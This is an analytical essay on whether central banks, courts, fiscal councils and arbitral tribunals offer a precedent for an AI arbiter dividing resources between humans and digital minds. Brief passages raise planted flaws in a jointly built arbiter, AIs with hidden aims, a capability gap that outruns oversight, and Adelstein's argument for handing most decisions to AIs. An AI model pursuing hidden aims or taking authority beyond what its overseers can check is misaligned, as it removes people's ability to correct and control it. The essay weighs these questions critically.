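# Independent expert bodies as a precedent for letting AI divide resources

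## Four kinds of independent body and the question they raise about AI

Independent expert bodies are institutions whose unelected members make or shape public decisions. The best known are central banks, which set interest rates, and constitutional courts, which can strike down laws. Others include fiscal councils, which check a government's budget plans, and international arbitral tribunals, which settle cross-border disputes. An *insulated body* is a public body whose members decide without instruction from elected politicians, who cannot easily dismiss them for their decisions. All four kinds fit that description to some degree, and all affect who gets what.

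Some writers think that suitably aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims match the ones people meant to give it, could hold similar authority. The hardest case is a dispute between people and machines. If humans and digital minds both have claims on energy, computing power and income, who may decide how much each side gets, and could it be an AI?

A *digital mind* is a possible computer-based being whose interests count morally. Nobody has established that any exist. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) finds that experts disagree about whether current AI systems are conscious and about what consciousness depends on. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), an early attempt to combine theories and expert judgements into a probability, concluded that the evidence weighs against 2024 language models being conscious, though much less heavily than it does against ELIZA, a simple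 chatbot from the 1960s.

Expectations about the future are higher. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) summarises a survey by Caviola and Saad of 67 people with relevant expertise. The median estimates were a 90% chance that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle and a 50% chance that they will exist by 2050. These figures are probably too high, since Caviola and Saad say their sample likely over-represented people who already found the idea plausible or important. In another survey, by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 6% of respondents thought that some current AI systems are conscious and 39% thought that some future ones will be, though the question had no "don't know" option.

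An AI system may not need to be conscious to have a claim. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's idea that, for political purposes, a person is anyone who has a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could have both without feeling anything. They don't think today's systems qualify, but think developers may soon be able to build ones that do.

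A society could also decline to create such beings. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes three types of policy: those that prevent the creation of digital minds, those that protect them from mistreatment, and those that integrate them into society, perhaps with rights to own property, make contracts or vote. Successful prevention would remove the question of how to divide resources with digital minds, while integration would make it a continuing political issue.

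### Why neither side is an obvious judge

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds could come to outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime, because anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and quickly. Each digital mind might also gain more welfare than a human from the same resources, because it needs no housing or medicine and could run many times faster than a brain. Shulman and Bostrom call a being this efficient a super-beneficiary. In one of their hypothetical cases, the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, so the choice would be between one month of human life and 120 months of digital life.

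Ordinary rules of fairness produce odd results under these conditions. If the state paid everyone an equal basic income out of taxes, each payment would shrink as copies multiplied, until a human could no longer live on it, though a digital mind still could. If the state paid according to benefit instead, most of the money would go to the digital minds, since a sum that buys a human one more day might buy one of them a year. Under majority voting, digital minds would form an enormous supermajority and control taxes, transfers and property law. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also point out that a system able to split into duplicates and merge them again has no obvious number of votes.

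Humans have a different advantage in the power they hold now. They own the property, write the laws and run the data centres. Under some contractarian theories, which derive fair terms from a bargain among the parties, that power would give them a claim to a large share. Shulman and Bostrom think contractarian reasoning comes dangerously close to "might makes right", and note that people once used similar defences of privilege to justify oppressing others. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the position of AIs with an imaginary digital mind called Emma, whose cognitive makeup resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma lives under laws and economic arrangements like everyone else, but she cannot vote, own property or sign a contract. A division of resources that humans drew up alone would also bind her without giving her a say.

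There may still be room for a bargain. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For an ordinary human, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, provided that digital minds make the world richer by many orders of magnitude. Without that growth, humans would be left with 0.01% of today's economy, which would be a catastrophe. Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to make the bargain last, because one side may later be able to override the other's interests. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a promise is hard to believe because the promiser will later gain by breaking it.

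In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that engineers could build "treaty bots", AI systems committed to enforcing an agreement, and that trustworthy AI could act as a neutral arbiter of disputed facts. Neither role involves deciding how to divide resources, and Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help parties reach a bargain than that it would help enforce one. An *AI arbiter*, an AI system whose rulings on entitlements are binding or treated as binding, would go further than either role.

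An AI arbiter would also have to earn the trust of both sides. Two rivals might build the system together, but the less skilled one could miss a flaw that the other had planted. Even if experts with direct access were satisfied that the system was honest, the public might not believe them. Humans might also suspect that an AI arbiter is too closely related to digital minds to be impartial, and digital minds could reply that humans trained it.

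### What the four bodies do

Societies already send some contested questions to outsiders through *delegation*, in which those who hold a power let another body exercise it on stated terms. Whoever delegates, such as a legislature or the two parties to a dispute, is the *principal* and may monitor, correct or end the use of the power.

A central bank issues public money and influences how much commercial banks lend, chiefly through interest rates. It usually aims to keep prices stable. In an independent central bank, a committee of unelected officials makes these decisions, according to van 't Klooster's *Central Banks* (2025). Committee members serve long, fixed terms and can lose their posts only for serious misconduct. At least 78 national constitutions mention the central bank, but the OECD's comparative study of constitutions finds that most countries leave the details to an ordinary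 law. A later parliament can usually change such a law, and courts decide how much protection it gives. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she fights President Trump's attempt to dismiss her. On the same day, it let presidents dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). A central bank moves resources mostly as a side effect. Raising interest rates to curb inflation also helps savers, hurts borrowers and may put some people out of work. Central bankers often describe their policy as neutral, but van 't Klooster rejects that description.

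A constitutional court decides whether laws and official acts comply with the constitution, and it can void those that do not. In Germany the two chambers of parliament each elect half of the sixteen judges, by a two-thirds majority, for a single term of twelve years. Judges therefore don't need to please politicians to win a second term. In the United States the Supreme Court does this work alongside ordinary appeals, and its judges serve for life. A legislature that dislikes a constitutional ruling has to amend the constitution, which normally takes more than a bare majority, or wait for new judges who may rule differently. The court reallocates resources by enforcing rights. If it holds that a welfare payment falls below what the constitution guarantees, the government must find the money, and somebody else pays more or receives less, though the judges do not usually specify who.

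Fiscal councils have much less power. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own fiscal rules. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, appoints the three people who lead this work, and a committee of the House of Commons must approve their appointment and any dismissal. Nobody needs to overrule the council, because it decides nothing about taxes or spending. Ministers can ignore its advice, though doing so would embarrass them and might raise the government's borrowing costs. Grants commissions also advise, but on a question that is openly about how to divide money. Australia's, which dates from 1933, recommends how to distribute federal revenue among the states, and the federal government decides.

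An international arbitral tribunal exists because the parties agreed to arbitrate, sometimes after the dispute began and sometimes years earlier in a treaty or contract. Typically each side names one arbitrator, and then the two sides, their arbitrators or a neutral authority choose a president. The tribunal may draw a boundary, divide seabed or set compensation. Its award is binding, and the loser generally can't appeal on the merits but can ask a court or a review committee to set the award aside on narrow grounds, such as corruption or a tribunal exceeding its powers. The arbitrators have some protection because they disband after ruling, although some may hope for another appointment.

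All four bodies can be involved in a *distributive choice*, a decision that makes some groups better off at the expense of others, but only the tribunal routinely divides a disputed thing. So the human precedent for AI depends on what job the AI is meant to do. An AI that set the price of computing power, without deciding how much each party got, would resemble a central bank. An AI that enforced a constitutional guarantee of some minimum for every human and every digital mind would resemble a court. An AI that worked out the consequences of several possible divisions and left the choice to others would resemble a fiscal council. An AI that fixed the shares itself would most resemble an arbitration tribunal, and in arbitration both sides normally agree to the tribunal first.

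### The right to decide, and its limits

*Legitimacy* is the right to decide for others. It differs from *acceptance*, which is whether people treat the decisions as binding. People may obey an occupying army, for example, even though it has no right to rule. They could easily accept decisions made by AI before it has any right to make them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on research suggesting that people may see AI systems as more competent and less biased than other humans, and may prefer them in roles where impartiality is critical. It gives the example of a business dispute in which no human is impartial enough for both parties. But it also raises the problem of an arbiter whose judgement is flawed. A judge's legitimacy depends on a framework of accountability, and it is far from clear how to reproduce one for AI agents that act independently.

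One possible source of legitimacy is good results. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. People need not understand how the authority thinks, but they must be able to judge its record. A central bank with an inflation target can pass this kind of test, at least in part, because anyone can compare the target with the published inflation figure. There is no equivalent figure for dividing resources between humans and digital minds. A policy that leaves humans with 0.01% of resources may look excellent if the measure is total welfare and terrible if it is relative shares, and an arbiter's results cannot show which measure is right.

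Legitimacy might instead come from procedure or consent. A constitutional court can appeal to the constitution that created it, and a tribunal to the agreement of the parties. Van ’t Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, argues that a government may in principle delegate political choices to unelected experts if doing so serves its own economic aims. On this view, the experts' authority comes from the elected government. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) rejects such delegation to algorithms for some decisions, including those that determine fundamental rights or have irreversible consequences. It holds that a human must take part in making these decisions and be accountable for them, however capable the system is. Consent is a separate problem when one party is an AI, because a developer could design the AI to agree to whatever it is offered. Bostrom and Shulman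 argue that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs in such cases.

Much also depends on the terms of the delegation. The *mandate* is the goal the body must pursue or the standard it must apply. US law requires the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates but, as van 't Klooster observes, it does not specify what to do when these goals conflict. The vaguer the mandate, the more the body chooses who gains. An instruction to divide resources "fairly" between humans and digital minds would let the arbiter decide nearly everything.

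The *remit* is the range of matters on which the body may decide. If two states ask a tribunal to fix their border, it may not also set their oil prices. An AI arbiter's remit could look narrow and still be wide. Authority over computing power alone would include control over something close to food and shelter for digital minds, and over how many of them could exist.

*Revocability* is the principal's practical ability to overrule the body, replace its members, change its mandate or abolish it. AI might have an advantage here. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws on administrative law, notes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than humans. That advantage may disappear as the *capability gap* grows between what a delegate can understand and do and what its overseers can check.

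Writers who weigh the human bodies against these conditions hold four main views. Some treat the bodies as a precedent, arguing that if a democracy may give unelected experts power over who gets what, it may give that power to a suitably aligned AI on similar terms. Others follow the former central banker Paul Tucker, who, as van 't Klooster presents him, would let experts pursue goals set by elected politicians but leave the major distributive choices to the politicians. A third group objects more broadly that knowing best gives nobody the right to rule, so unelected bodies lack authority even when they decide well. This objection draws on what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost argues that an AI far more capable than its overseers would be a different kind of delegate, because delegation to humans works only while those who delegate can monitor the delegate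 and take the power back.

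## The case for treating these bodies as a precedent for AI

Those who treat independent bodies as a precedent for AI think that the reasons for creating them don't depend on the officials being human. Step by step, their case runs as follows:

1. A majority often gains by breaking a promise about who gets what. People who foresee this stop relying on its promises, and everyone may end up worse off, including the majority.
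2. A democracy may solve this problem by handing the decision to an unelected body, even if the decision favours some groups over others, provided that elected politicians choose the goal and can take the power back.
3. Such a body has authority because of the terms of the delegation and the quality of its decisions. Its members need not be elected, or human.
4. A suitably aligned AI could decide at least as well as human experts, on the same terms.
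5. Dividing resources between humans and digital minds is a decision of the same sort.

Therefore a democracy may give a suitably aligned AI authority over that division.

### A promise that nobody believes

The case begins with the commitment problem, which *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, and the government says it will never pay for dams. Builders know that once the houses are up, a sensible government will protect them, so they build and the government pays for the dams. The government makes the best available choice at each moment and still does worse than if a law had banned the houses.

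Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, apply the same reasoning to inflation. Their government dislikes inflation but gains when prices rise faster than people expected, because the surprise lowers unemployment for a while or shrinks the real value of public debt. If π is the inflation rate in per cent, a simple version of their government tries to minimise this loss:

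½π² − b(π − expected π)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of a surprise, and b measures how large that benefit is. With b = 4, three outcomes are possible:

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government breaks a promise that people believed | 0% | 4% | −8 (a gain) |
| Nobody believes the promise | 4% | 4% | 8 |
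| The promise binds the government | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If people believed the government's promise, the government would want to break it. People can work this out, so they will expect 4% inflation, and the government's best choice is then to deliver it. Inflation of 3% would be lower than people expected and would raise the loss to 8.5, as would inflation of 5%. The country therefore gets 4% inflation and no extra output, whereas a binding promise of zero inflation would have reduced the loss to zero.

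A government that cares about its reputation will do somewhat better. Suppose people respond to a broken promise by expecting 4% inflation for one year and then trust the government again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the government 8 now and loses it 8 next year, so it will break the promise if it cares even slightly less about next year than this one. It can still credibly promise a higher rate. On these assumptions, the lowest such rate is about 0.2% if it counts next year's losses at 90% of their value, and about 1.3% if it counts them at half.

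Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might legislate simple rules that took effect only after two years, which would leave little room for surprises. They did not propose an independent central bank. Rogoff (1985) later showed, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the society does. In the example, a banker who minds inflation four times as much as the public would settle at 1% inflation, and the public's loss would fall from 8 to ½. Rogoff also found a drawback, which is that such a banker lets employment swing too much after large shocks. The ideal banker therefore gives inflation more weight than the public does, but not infinite weight.

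A well-chosen mandate might have the same effect. According to *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, legislators could set the bank's inflation target below the rate they want, by the amount the bank tends to overshoot. In this example, they would tell it to aim for −4% so that inflation ends up at zero.

These results make it harder to say what "suitably aligned" means. Barro and Gordon's government arrives at 4% because it has the same aims as a typical citizen. An AI that did whatever the public wanted at each moment would arrive there too. To solve a commitment problem, the AI would have to stick to what the public had promised even after the public wanted something else.

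### From inflation to a share for digital minds

A majority could face a similar problem with digital minds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans produce 100 units of income a year on their own and that digital minds would add another 100 if they chose to work. The human majority promises them 40. If it keeps the promise, humans get 160 and digital minds get 40. But once the work is done, the majority could keep all 200. Digital minds that foresee this won't work, and humans will have only 100. Humans are therefore 60 units better off if their promise is binding.

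This depends on digital minds being able to refuse to work. If a developer can build one that works just as hard without pay, the majority loses nothing by cheating and has no selfish reason to bind itself. The case for paying would then be purely moral. Concern for its reputation may not restrain the majority much either, because a majority that could seize everything at once and never need the other side again would face no later consequences for cheating.

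Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein address a closely related problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They worry that when humans and powerful AIs have different goals, either side may attack first because neither can trust the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides can profit from many small exchanges and have a reason to keep the peace. Ordinary courts would enforce the bargains. This proposal is more modest than an AI arbiter and leaves the terms to the parties.

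An arbiter might still be useful if circumstances changed too fast for fixed rules or contracts. A promise of 40 units could become absurd if the number of digital minds rose a thousandfold. But the commitment problem doesn't determine what the new figure should be. Humans in the illustration gain from any binding promise below 100, whether it is 10, 40 or 90. Inflation is an easier case because everyone in Barro and Gordon's model prefers zero inflation to 4%. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households. Humans and digital minds would also disagree about the shares, and a delegate's ability to hold a majority to its word gives it no claim to choose them.

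### Blinder's proposal for taxes

Alan Blinder's *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) is the best-known attempt to extend the central bank model to an openly distributive subject. Blinder drew on his time as an adviser in the Clinton White House and then as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. He wrote that White House discussions might begin with a policy's merits but soon turned to which interest groups would oppose it, whereas people at the Federal Reserve argued about the merits.

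Blinder gave three reasons for keeping monetary policy away from politicians. It is technical, which he thought the least important reason. Its effects take a long time to appear. And the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit, which tempts anyone facing an election to put it off. He then noticed that all three reasons also apply to tax policy. At first that made him doubt whether central banks should be independent, but later he wondered instead whether tax policy should be more like monetary policy.

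He sketched an independent tax authority, "without necessarily advocating such a change". The president would appoint its members for fixed terms and could dismiss them only for cause. They would have to explain their reasoning in detail and open their supporting material to the public. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, which activities to encourage and what distribution to aim for. It could then let the authority settle some of the details on its own, or have it draft the whole package for Congress to approve or reject. Congress had already done something similar when it could not agree on which military bases to close. It left the list to a commission and kept a single vote on the result.

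Blinder's proposal supports much of the argument about AI, but not the part about deciding shares. He asks whether to cut a tax on capital gains if the cut would raise investment and favour the rich, and answers that this "is a question for legislators, not technocrats." He also sees a genuine dilemma in policies that help or hurt identifiable groups. Lobbying does the most damage there, which is a reason to bring in experts, but these policies also require the most judgement about who deserves to win. He suggests that voters might decide which policies to use for redistribution and leave those to politicians. Dividing resources between humans and digital minds would be a very clear case of redistribution.

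In *Bank on Democracy*, Sheri Berman and Kathleen McNamara (1999) praised Blinder for being honest about where his reasoning led and accepted the parallel, but drew the opposite conclusion. Health care and Social Security, America's public pension system, are also complicated, and politicians are short-sighted about those too. If that isn't enough reason to take them away from elected politicians, they argued, it isn't enough for interest rates either. Their reply doesn't prove Blinder wrong, because someone could accept his reasoning in full and insulate more policies. But it shows that comparing AI to central banks can also weaken the case for central banks, since a reader who finds an AI arbiter unacceptable may reasonably start to doubt the central bank.

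Blinder's comparison has some economic support. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists tax policy and bank regulation, alongside monetary policy, as areas where governments can do better by limiting their own discretion. But Congress has never created the tax authority he proposed. Blinder suspected that voters would answer his general question "with a resounding yes", but he offered no poll. Decades later, Blinder (2024) still thought that economists had little influence on policy and described the Federal Reserve as "remarkably apolitical".

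### Expertise, impartiality and speed

Expertise alone is a weak reason for giving a body the final say. Tucker, a former central banker, points out in his lecture slides *Unelected Power* (2023) that an independent body could give its expert advice in public and leave the decision to a politician. Similarly, an AI that knows better than anyone how much energy a digital mind needs can publish the figure. There has to be another reason why its view of the shares should bind people who disagree.

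One candidate is the old rule that nobody should judge their own case. Humans would break it if they set the division alone, and so would digital minds. Tucker treats fair adjudication as a separate ground for insulation, but thinks it cannot justify a power to issue rules. On that view, it could justify insulating an AI that decided whether a particular company owed a particular digital mind its wages, but not one that wrote the formula for everyone's share. The AI would also have to be impartial, and either side might doubt that it was, given the earlier arguments about planted flaws and kinship.

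A newer argument is that if digital minds can run many times faster than brains, disputes over computing power might arise and do damage before a human committee could meet. The existing bodies offer little support for this. Blinder describes the pace at the Federal Reserve as "deliberate, sometimes plodding", and he wanted independence partly because monetary policy benefits from patience. Fast markets do use automatic rules, and an AI could apply a formula within seconds without having any say in choosing it.

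Raz's view of authority offers a more general defence. His "service conception", set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats authority as a service to those under it. When two people bring a dispute to an arbitrator, the arbitrator should decide using reasons that already apply to them, such as what they agreed and what each of them did. The two people should then follow the ruling instead of going over those reasons again, or there would have been no point in asking. The usual test of authority is whether people will do better by following its rulings than by trying to work things out for themselves.

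Raz's test does not require the arbitrator to be human, so it suits the argument about AI well. If people have good reason to treat digital minds fairly but are bad at judging what fairness requires, an AI that is better at judging this could have authority over them. However, Raz allows that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and how a society shares its resources may be one of them. His test also applies person by person, so the same AI could have authority over a digital mind that does better by following it but not over a human who doesn't.

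### Adelstein's argument for handing off

Matthew Adelstein goes further than any of these writers. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which he wrote as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including how to divide up the resources of space. He thinks developers could make AIs more virtuous than humans, since evolution shaped humans without regard to morality. He also thinks AIs could become much better at reasoning and keep up with technological change that is too fast for people. He wants them to reflect on moral questions and change their minds, because he thinks preserving the values of any one century forever would be a disaster.

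He would not hand over power to today's systems. Before most critical decisions pass to AI, he wants to see:

- **Alignment:** strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, from their behaviour in important situations or from inspection of their inner workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** a real interest in moral truth and an ability that professional philosophers would recognise as better than the best humans'.
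- **No lock-in:** a willingness to revise their values in response to new evidence.
- **Coherence:** preferences that stay fairly stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** enough for the decisions in question, and immense superiority to humans before they take over most decisions.
- **Testing:** success with lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then a period in which humans make major decisions in consultation with AI.

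Philosophical aptitude may be the hardest of these to check. In an interview with Adelstein published by Forethought, a research organisation, the host doubted that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy as reliably as the plan requires. The two also discussed whether humans could recognise philosophy that was better than their own. Adelstein compares a human veto over a wise AI to a beginner's veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But a beginner can see who won a chess game, and a division of resources has no such result to check.

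Adelstein offers several replies to the objection that a handoff would disenfranchise humans. He expects almost all future beings who can feel to be digital, so keeping power with humans might exclude far more beings than a handoff would. Humans could also keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. And he finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because it leads to good decisions. He notes that societies already exclude children from voting and that adults let representatives decide for them.

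The proposal about the solar system is the most promising of these replies, because it could satisfy people who never accept his moral views, though somebody would still have to set the boundary and enforce it. His point about numbers holds only if vast numbers of digital minds exist and AI decision-makers are more likely than humans to respect them. Many of his opponents deny his claim that participation matters only for its results. Children are also excluded from voting only until they grow up.

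Adelstein draws comparisons with elected representatives and future generations, not with central banks. One of his preferred routes is to give digital minds political rights and let them become the majority. AIs would then rule as voters rather than as delegates on fixed terms, so the precedent of independent bodies would have little bearing. But he also says an early handoff should ideally be reversible, which would make it more like delegation.

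### How far the human bodies support the argument

Anyone who accepts central banks and constitutional courts already accepts that a democracy can bind itself and let unelected people make decisions with winners and losers. Blinder compares Congress to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. He considers the arrangement democratic because Congress delegated the power, chose the goals and can take the power back, and because politicians appoint the officials, who owe the public an explanation. Someone who accepts all this for economists but rejects it for AI needs to name a relevant difference.

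We cannot conclude from the record of these bodies that an AI would decide as well as they do. Even if insulation from politics lowers inflation, which Berman and McNamara dispute, that is evidence about human officials with a fairly clear target. It doesn't establish whether an AI that passed every laboratory test would keep a promise to digital minds when most humans wanted to break it.

Dividing resources with digital minds may also be a different sort of decision from the ones these bodies make. Savers and borrowers both vote for the Congress that writes the Federal Reserve's mandate, so both have some say in the Fed's goal, even when pursuing it hurts them. Digital minds would have no say in an AI arbiter's mandate if they couldn't vote, but if they could vote and outnumbered humans, they could write it themselves. Letting elected politicians choose the goal works when people already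 agree on who can vote, and here that would be part of the dispute.

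## The view that experts may apply a division but not set it

Paul Tucker agrees that a democracy may ask an independent body to keep its promises for it. But he points out that most of government has trouble making believable promises. If that were enough to justify delegation, politicians could hand over almost everything, including tax policy. He therefore adds limits based on democratic values, and one of them would stop an AI arbiter from choosing how much humans and digital minds each receive.

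### Tucker's conditions

Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) contains seven conditions for creating an insulated body, which he would apply after a wide public debate. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them in full. Four matter most here:

1. People broadly agree on the purpose, and their agreement is fairly stable. Tucker contrasts financial stability with environmental policy, on which preferences are less settled.
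2. There is a real commitment problem, so politicians who kept control would be tempted to abandon the policy later.
3. The legislature can state the goal clearly enough for others to monitor it. If there are several goals, it should rank them.
4. The body will not have to make "big choices on distributional trade-offs or society's values", or shift political power from one group to another. Tucker's examples of what this excludes are tax and social security.

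He also wants tools that experts expect to work, a legislature that can supervise the body, and a society that rewards officials with esteem for sticking to their goal.

Ranking the goals limits how much officials can choose. If the law required a central bank to control inflation first and consider employment only after that, the bank would not have to weigh a saver's loss against a worker's job. The Federal Reserve's goals are not ranked this way. Money and Banking accepts that the Fed falls short of Tucker's conditions in this and other ways, but still finds the case for its independence compelling.

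Tucker would keep distribution with politicians because voters can dismiss them. Someone who loses from a tax change can blame the government of the day and try to replace it without losing faith in democracy. If an official whom voters cannot remove imposes the same loss, that person can only blame the system. Tucker expects this to erode trust slowly.

A division between humans and digital minds would probably meet Tucker's second condition, at least if digital minds could refuse to work. It would fail the first because people disagree about what digital minds deserve, and the fourth because the whole decision is about who gets what. It would meet the third if the goal were something anyone with the right meters could check, such as giving digital minds 30% of a country's computing power, but not if the goal were to give them "a fair share". So the conditions would allow an expert body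 to deliver the 30% but not to choose that figure.

### Efficiency and redistribution

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone made a similar distinction in writing about European regulators. In *Europe's 'Democratic Deficit'* (1998) he separated policies that aim at efficiency, which can make everyone better off, from policies that redistribute, which help some people at the expense of others. He thought independent experts could run the first kind and justify themselves by their results, but that redistribution had to be decided by a majority of voters, or of politicians who answer to them.

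In the earlier example, where the work of digital minds raises income from 100 units to 200, the increase is a gain in efficiency and the size of their share is a question of distribution. One promise has to both secure the gain and set the share, because digital minds won't start work until they know what they will be paid. But a legislature could still choose the share, say 40 units, and a separate, independent body could make sure that nobody took it back.

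Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied to Majone in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006) that much regulation has losers as well as winners. They are right that few policies are purely about efficiency, so Majone's distinction is better treated as a matter of degree. A safety standard for toys benefits nearly every family, though it costs some manufacturers money. A rule reserving part of the electricity grid for digital minds would mostly move electricity from one group to another.

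### What politicians and officials try to maximise

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini built a model to show which tasks voters should want to give to officials. Officials and politicians in the model differ only in what they are rewarded for, so officials aren't assumed to be cleverer or more honest.

The result of a policy, y, is the sum of the policymaker's ability, θ, and effort, a:

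y = θ + a

Effort is a burden, and policymakers choose how hard to work before they know how good they are at the task. Everyone else sees the result but can't tell how much of it came from ability.

An official wants to appear able to professional peers and future employers. Every improvement in the result helps, so the official maximises their expected reputation, net of effort. A politician wants to win the next election. Voters will keep the politician if the result is at least as good as they would expect from an average replacement, so the politician maximises the probability of reaching that threshold, net of effort. Beating it by a wide margin brings no extra reward.

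This difference explains why technical tasks, on which ability varies widely between people, favour officials. If ability follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and holding office and having a good reputation are each worth one unit, then the marginal reward for effort is 1 for the official and about 0.4/σ for the politician. If effort a costs ½a², each works until a equals that reward. The official's effort is then always 1, while the politician's is 2 when σ is 0.2 and 0.2 when σ is 2. When ability varies that much, differences in talent will probably decide the election anyway, so the politician has little reason to try.

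Alesina and Tabellini add that an official's peers can judge technical work better than most voters can. But poor monitoring doesn't by itself favour politicians or officials, because both work less when luck also affects the result and nobody can separate it from ability.

### Cutting the cake

The model changes when the policymaker also has to divide what the policy produces. Suppose that three voters expect a cake of 90 units. A politician needs only two votes, so they split the cake equally between two voters and give the third nothing. Nobody knows whom a challenger would favour, so each voter expects an average of 30 from a replacement. The two favoured voters will keep the politician as long as half the cake is more than 30, so the politician can produce a cake of just over 60 and still win. A politician who can redistribute therefore works less hard. Redistribution has no effect on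 how hard an official works, because an official's reputation depends on the size of the cake and not on how it is divided.

With a cake of 90, the shares might be:

| Who cuts the cake | Shares | A voter's chance of getting nothing |
|---|---|---|
| An official with instructions to treat voters equally | 30, 30, 30 | None |
| A politician | 45, 45, 0 | 1 in 3 |
| An official with no instructions, who happens to give it all to one voter | 90, 0, 0 | 2 in 3 |

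Alesina and Tabellini ask which arrangement voters would choose before they knew who would be in the majority. The average share is 30 in every row, so voters who don't mind risk would care only about the size of the cake and would choose the official. Voters who dislike risk would like the fair official even more, but they might prefer the politician to an official who divides the cake arbitrarily. So the 2007 paper doesn't settle whether politicians or officials should handle redistributive tasks. The answer depends on whether voters can tell the official what fairness requires and trust the official to do it.

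Alesina and Tabellini cite Stuti Khemani's research on India as evidence that this sometimes works. A non-political commission there shared money among the states more equitably than a commission of politicians did. They also explain that such arrangements are rare because redistribution helps politicians build winning coalitions, which gives them a selfish reason to keep control of it even when voters would be better off with an official in charge.

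In an earlier draft, Alesina and Tabellini (2003) were less favourable to officials, concluding that politicians tend to be the better choice when redistribution sets large groups of voters against each other. They argued that it is easier to judge someone's talent from the size of the total than from how they divide it, and that precise instructions for dividing it may be hard to write in advance. Even if voters solved their commitment problem at first by giving the job to a fair official, a majority that expected to do better under a politician would want to take it back, and the same problem would then threaten the new body.

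The draft favoured officials in a different kind of conflict, where a small lobby stands to gain at the expense of the general public, because a lobby can legally help a politician win re-election but would have to bribe an official. Both kinds of conflict could arise over digital minds. Humans and digital minds would be two large groups, which suggests that politicians should choose the shares. But the companies that own data centres might be a small lobby that would gain a lot from quietly changing the details, which is a reason to have someone else apply the shares.

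Alesina and Tabellini suggested an arrangement for income tax that resembles Blinder's tax authority. The legislature would keep the main distributive choice by deciding how much redistribution it wanted, and an independent body would design the rates and exemptions. Politicians would then find it harder to hide favours in the details, although the body's officials might take bribes.

The draft also supports Tucker's condition about settled preferences. An official keeps following the original instructions after the public changes its mind, whereas a politician adapts. That rigidity is useful when the public is tempted to break a promise, but it would be harmful if people had fixed digital minds' share of resources while knowing little about them and later learned they had made a serious mistake.

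The model only partly applies to AI. Officials work hard on technical tasks to advance their careers, but an AI arbiter has no career, so its developers would have to give it suitable aims in some other way. Giving the arbiter clear instructions would still be a problem, and perhaps a harder one. "Treat voters equally" is a clear rule in the model because there are always three voters. If digital minds can copy themselves, people will disagree about how many shares there should be.

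### When an unaccountable judge does better

Officials may also care about doing what they think is right, a motive that Alesina and Tabellini leave out. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole include it in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), which uses "judge" for any official whom voters cannot remove. In their model, only some judges and politicians share the public's interests, and voters can't tell in advance which ones do.

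Elections help voters remove politicians with the wrong aims, but they also give a good politician a reason to choose a popular policy she knows is mistaken. Suppose the public must choose between two policies and its favourite is the right one 60% of the time. A politician who is desperate to stay in office always picks the favourite, so she is right 60% of the time. A judge knows which policy is better and picks it if she shares the public's interests. If there is a 75% chance that she does, she is right 75% of the time. If the chance is only 50%, the public would be better off with the politician.

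Maskin and Tirole concluded that unaccountable officials do best when the public knows little about the question, good information is costly to gather, and it takes a long time to see whether a decision was right. Many technical decisions meet these conditions. For an AI arbiter, the equivalent of the 75% would be the chance that its developers had succeeded in aligning it. Greater intelligence would not make up for a low chance of alignment, because an AI with the wrong aims would use its knowledge to pursue them.

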